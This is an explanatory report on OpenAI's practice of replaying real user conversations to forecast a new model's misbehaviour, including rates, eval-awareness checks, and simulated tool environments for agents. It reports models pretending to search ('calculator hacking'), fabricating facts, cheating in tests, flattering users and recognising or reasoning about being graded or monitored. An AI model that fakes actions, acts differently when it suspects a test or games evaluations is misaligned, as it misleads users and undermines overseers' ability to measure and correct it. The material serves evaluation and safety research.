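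OpenAI says the automated audit would have found the habit before GPT-5.1's release, but the team ran that audit later, when it already knew about the problem. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence, since it concerns a single misbehaviour that was fairly common.

The case is still a good argument against relying only on a list of harms. It is hard to imagine a workshop or a failure analysis producing "uses the browser to do sums". But the team had to define the habit before counting it, and the audit made assumptions about what to look for. It searched for misaligned behaviour by the model, which would probably not include a chatbot honestly giving an applicant the wrong deadline. Calculator hacking is a system error, but no one has yet specified who is harmed, or how, when a chatbot pretends to search.

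Even though the habit was on the list, GPT-5.4 showed it at 21 times the forecast rate, the largest error in the study. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to technical differences between the simulation and the live service. They checked this by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, where any gap from the real rate must come from those differences. They estimate that without them, the largest error in the study would have been a factor of about 2.5. They say they have since fixed the main cause.

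An audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kind of misbehaviour. Misbehaviour that occurs once in 35,000 replies would appear about 20 times in a sample of that size, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The result therefore rules out new kinds of misbehaviour that common, provided the audit catches everything that appears at least ten times. That assumption is generous, because the audit has only one known success.

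### Do models take the replay for a test?

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. To see how recognisable the replays were, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. It labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and 98.9% to 100% of those from ordinary evaluations. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py" made the evaluations recognisable. In most of the real conversations it mislabelled, people were trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork.

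The team also looked at the reasoning the model wrote before replying. GPT-5.2 reasoned about how somebody might grade or monitor it 0.12% of the time in real conversations, compared with 62% to 76% of the time in tests of its honesty and obedience. The rate in the replays was again close to the rate in real use.

These replays were easier to make realistic than those in a true forecast would be, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own old conversations. A new model has to continue a conversation in which another model wrote the earlier replies, and it might detect that those replies are not its own.

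It is also unclear how much models' recognition of tests distorts results. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in safety tests with their behaviour in similar real tasks. All six behaved worse in the tests, although models that suspect a test might be expected to behave better. Telling a model that it was in a test did not significantly change its behaviour, but telling it what the test measured had a large effect. Researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic gave an automated tester real instructions, tools and code to build its tests from. The tests' realism score rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of cheating did not change significantly.

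So the better argument for replaying real conversations may be that they contain ordinary requests in their usual proportions. Replaying them also helps hide the test, but nobody has established precisely how much that adds.

### One reply, and yesterday's users

The simulation stops after a single reply, so the user never responds to the new model. If a new model flatters people a little more than the old one, a lonely user in real use might open up, come back every evening and get more flattery. The replay would miss this because the old model shaped each conversation and the new model adds only one message. This could explain the poor forecast for emotional reliance, though a single category can't show that it was the cause. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, but they describe those experiments as preliminary.

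Future users may also ask for different things. Rates varied from week to week even while the model stayed the same, and for a typical category this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next. Updates to the models' instructions may explain some of this variation. Williams and colleagues now think they should have replayed only the most recent conversations.

Old conversations are less useful for predicting misbehaviour when a model can do something new. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures.

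Agents run commands and edit files, so an unreleased model working on live systems could do the damage that the forecast is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has a second model simulate the tools' responses using the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of past responses. When another model was given a real run and a simulated one and had to pick the real one, it wrongly picked the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model didn't have the extra material, the figure was 11.6%.

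OpenAI has kept using the method. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Rare harms and particular groups

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million messages would have a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Yet if ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users sent just one message each, it would happen 90 times a week. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying risky conversations more often and correcting the rates for the extra sampling. For now, OpenAI relies on red teaming and targeted tests for these rare failures.

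Neither the post nor the paper gives results by affected group, so readers can't tell whether teenagers or Spanish speakers, for example, get more bad replies than other users. Two of the categories, hate and sexual content involving minors, concern the people a reply is about, not the people who receive it.

OpenAI could report rates for some groups without learning anything more about its users. For example, it could group conversations by language, which is clear from the text. Rare harms would need a larger sample. If 5% of 700,000 replies were in a given language, only one of those 35,000 replies would contain unsafe help with self-harm at GPT-5.4's overall rate. The same replies would contain about 113 cases of fabricated facts, enough for a first comparison.

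All these rates are shares of all replies, and the rate among replies to users at risk could be much higher. GPT-5.4's rate of unsafe replies about self-harm was 3.7 in 100,000. If 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts, as OpenAI estimated in 2025, and all the unsafe replies went to those messages, about 7% of the replies to them were unsafe. Neither figure measures injuries, which the simulation can't forecast because it doesn't show what the user did next.

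### Has anyone else tried it?

No independent team appears to have replicated the results. The closest to a replication is Sheahan and Carroll (2026), *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, a companion study by two of the same researchers. They replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose users had agreed to make their chats public in 2023 and 2024. In the main paper's version of this experiment, the average error factor was 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data. Replaying the public chats also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate.

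That is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old, and it means outsiders could make their own forecasts, though they would need OpenAI's records to check them. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six misbehaviours most connected with agents, which people seldom used when WildChat was collecting chats.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from November 2026, describes a six-week project in which staff from the outside research group will work at OpenAI and examine how well the company's internal alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking.
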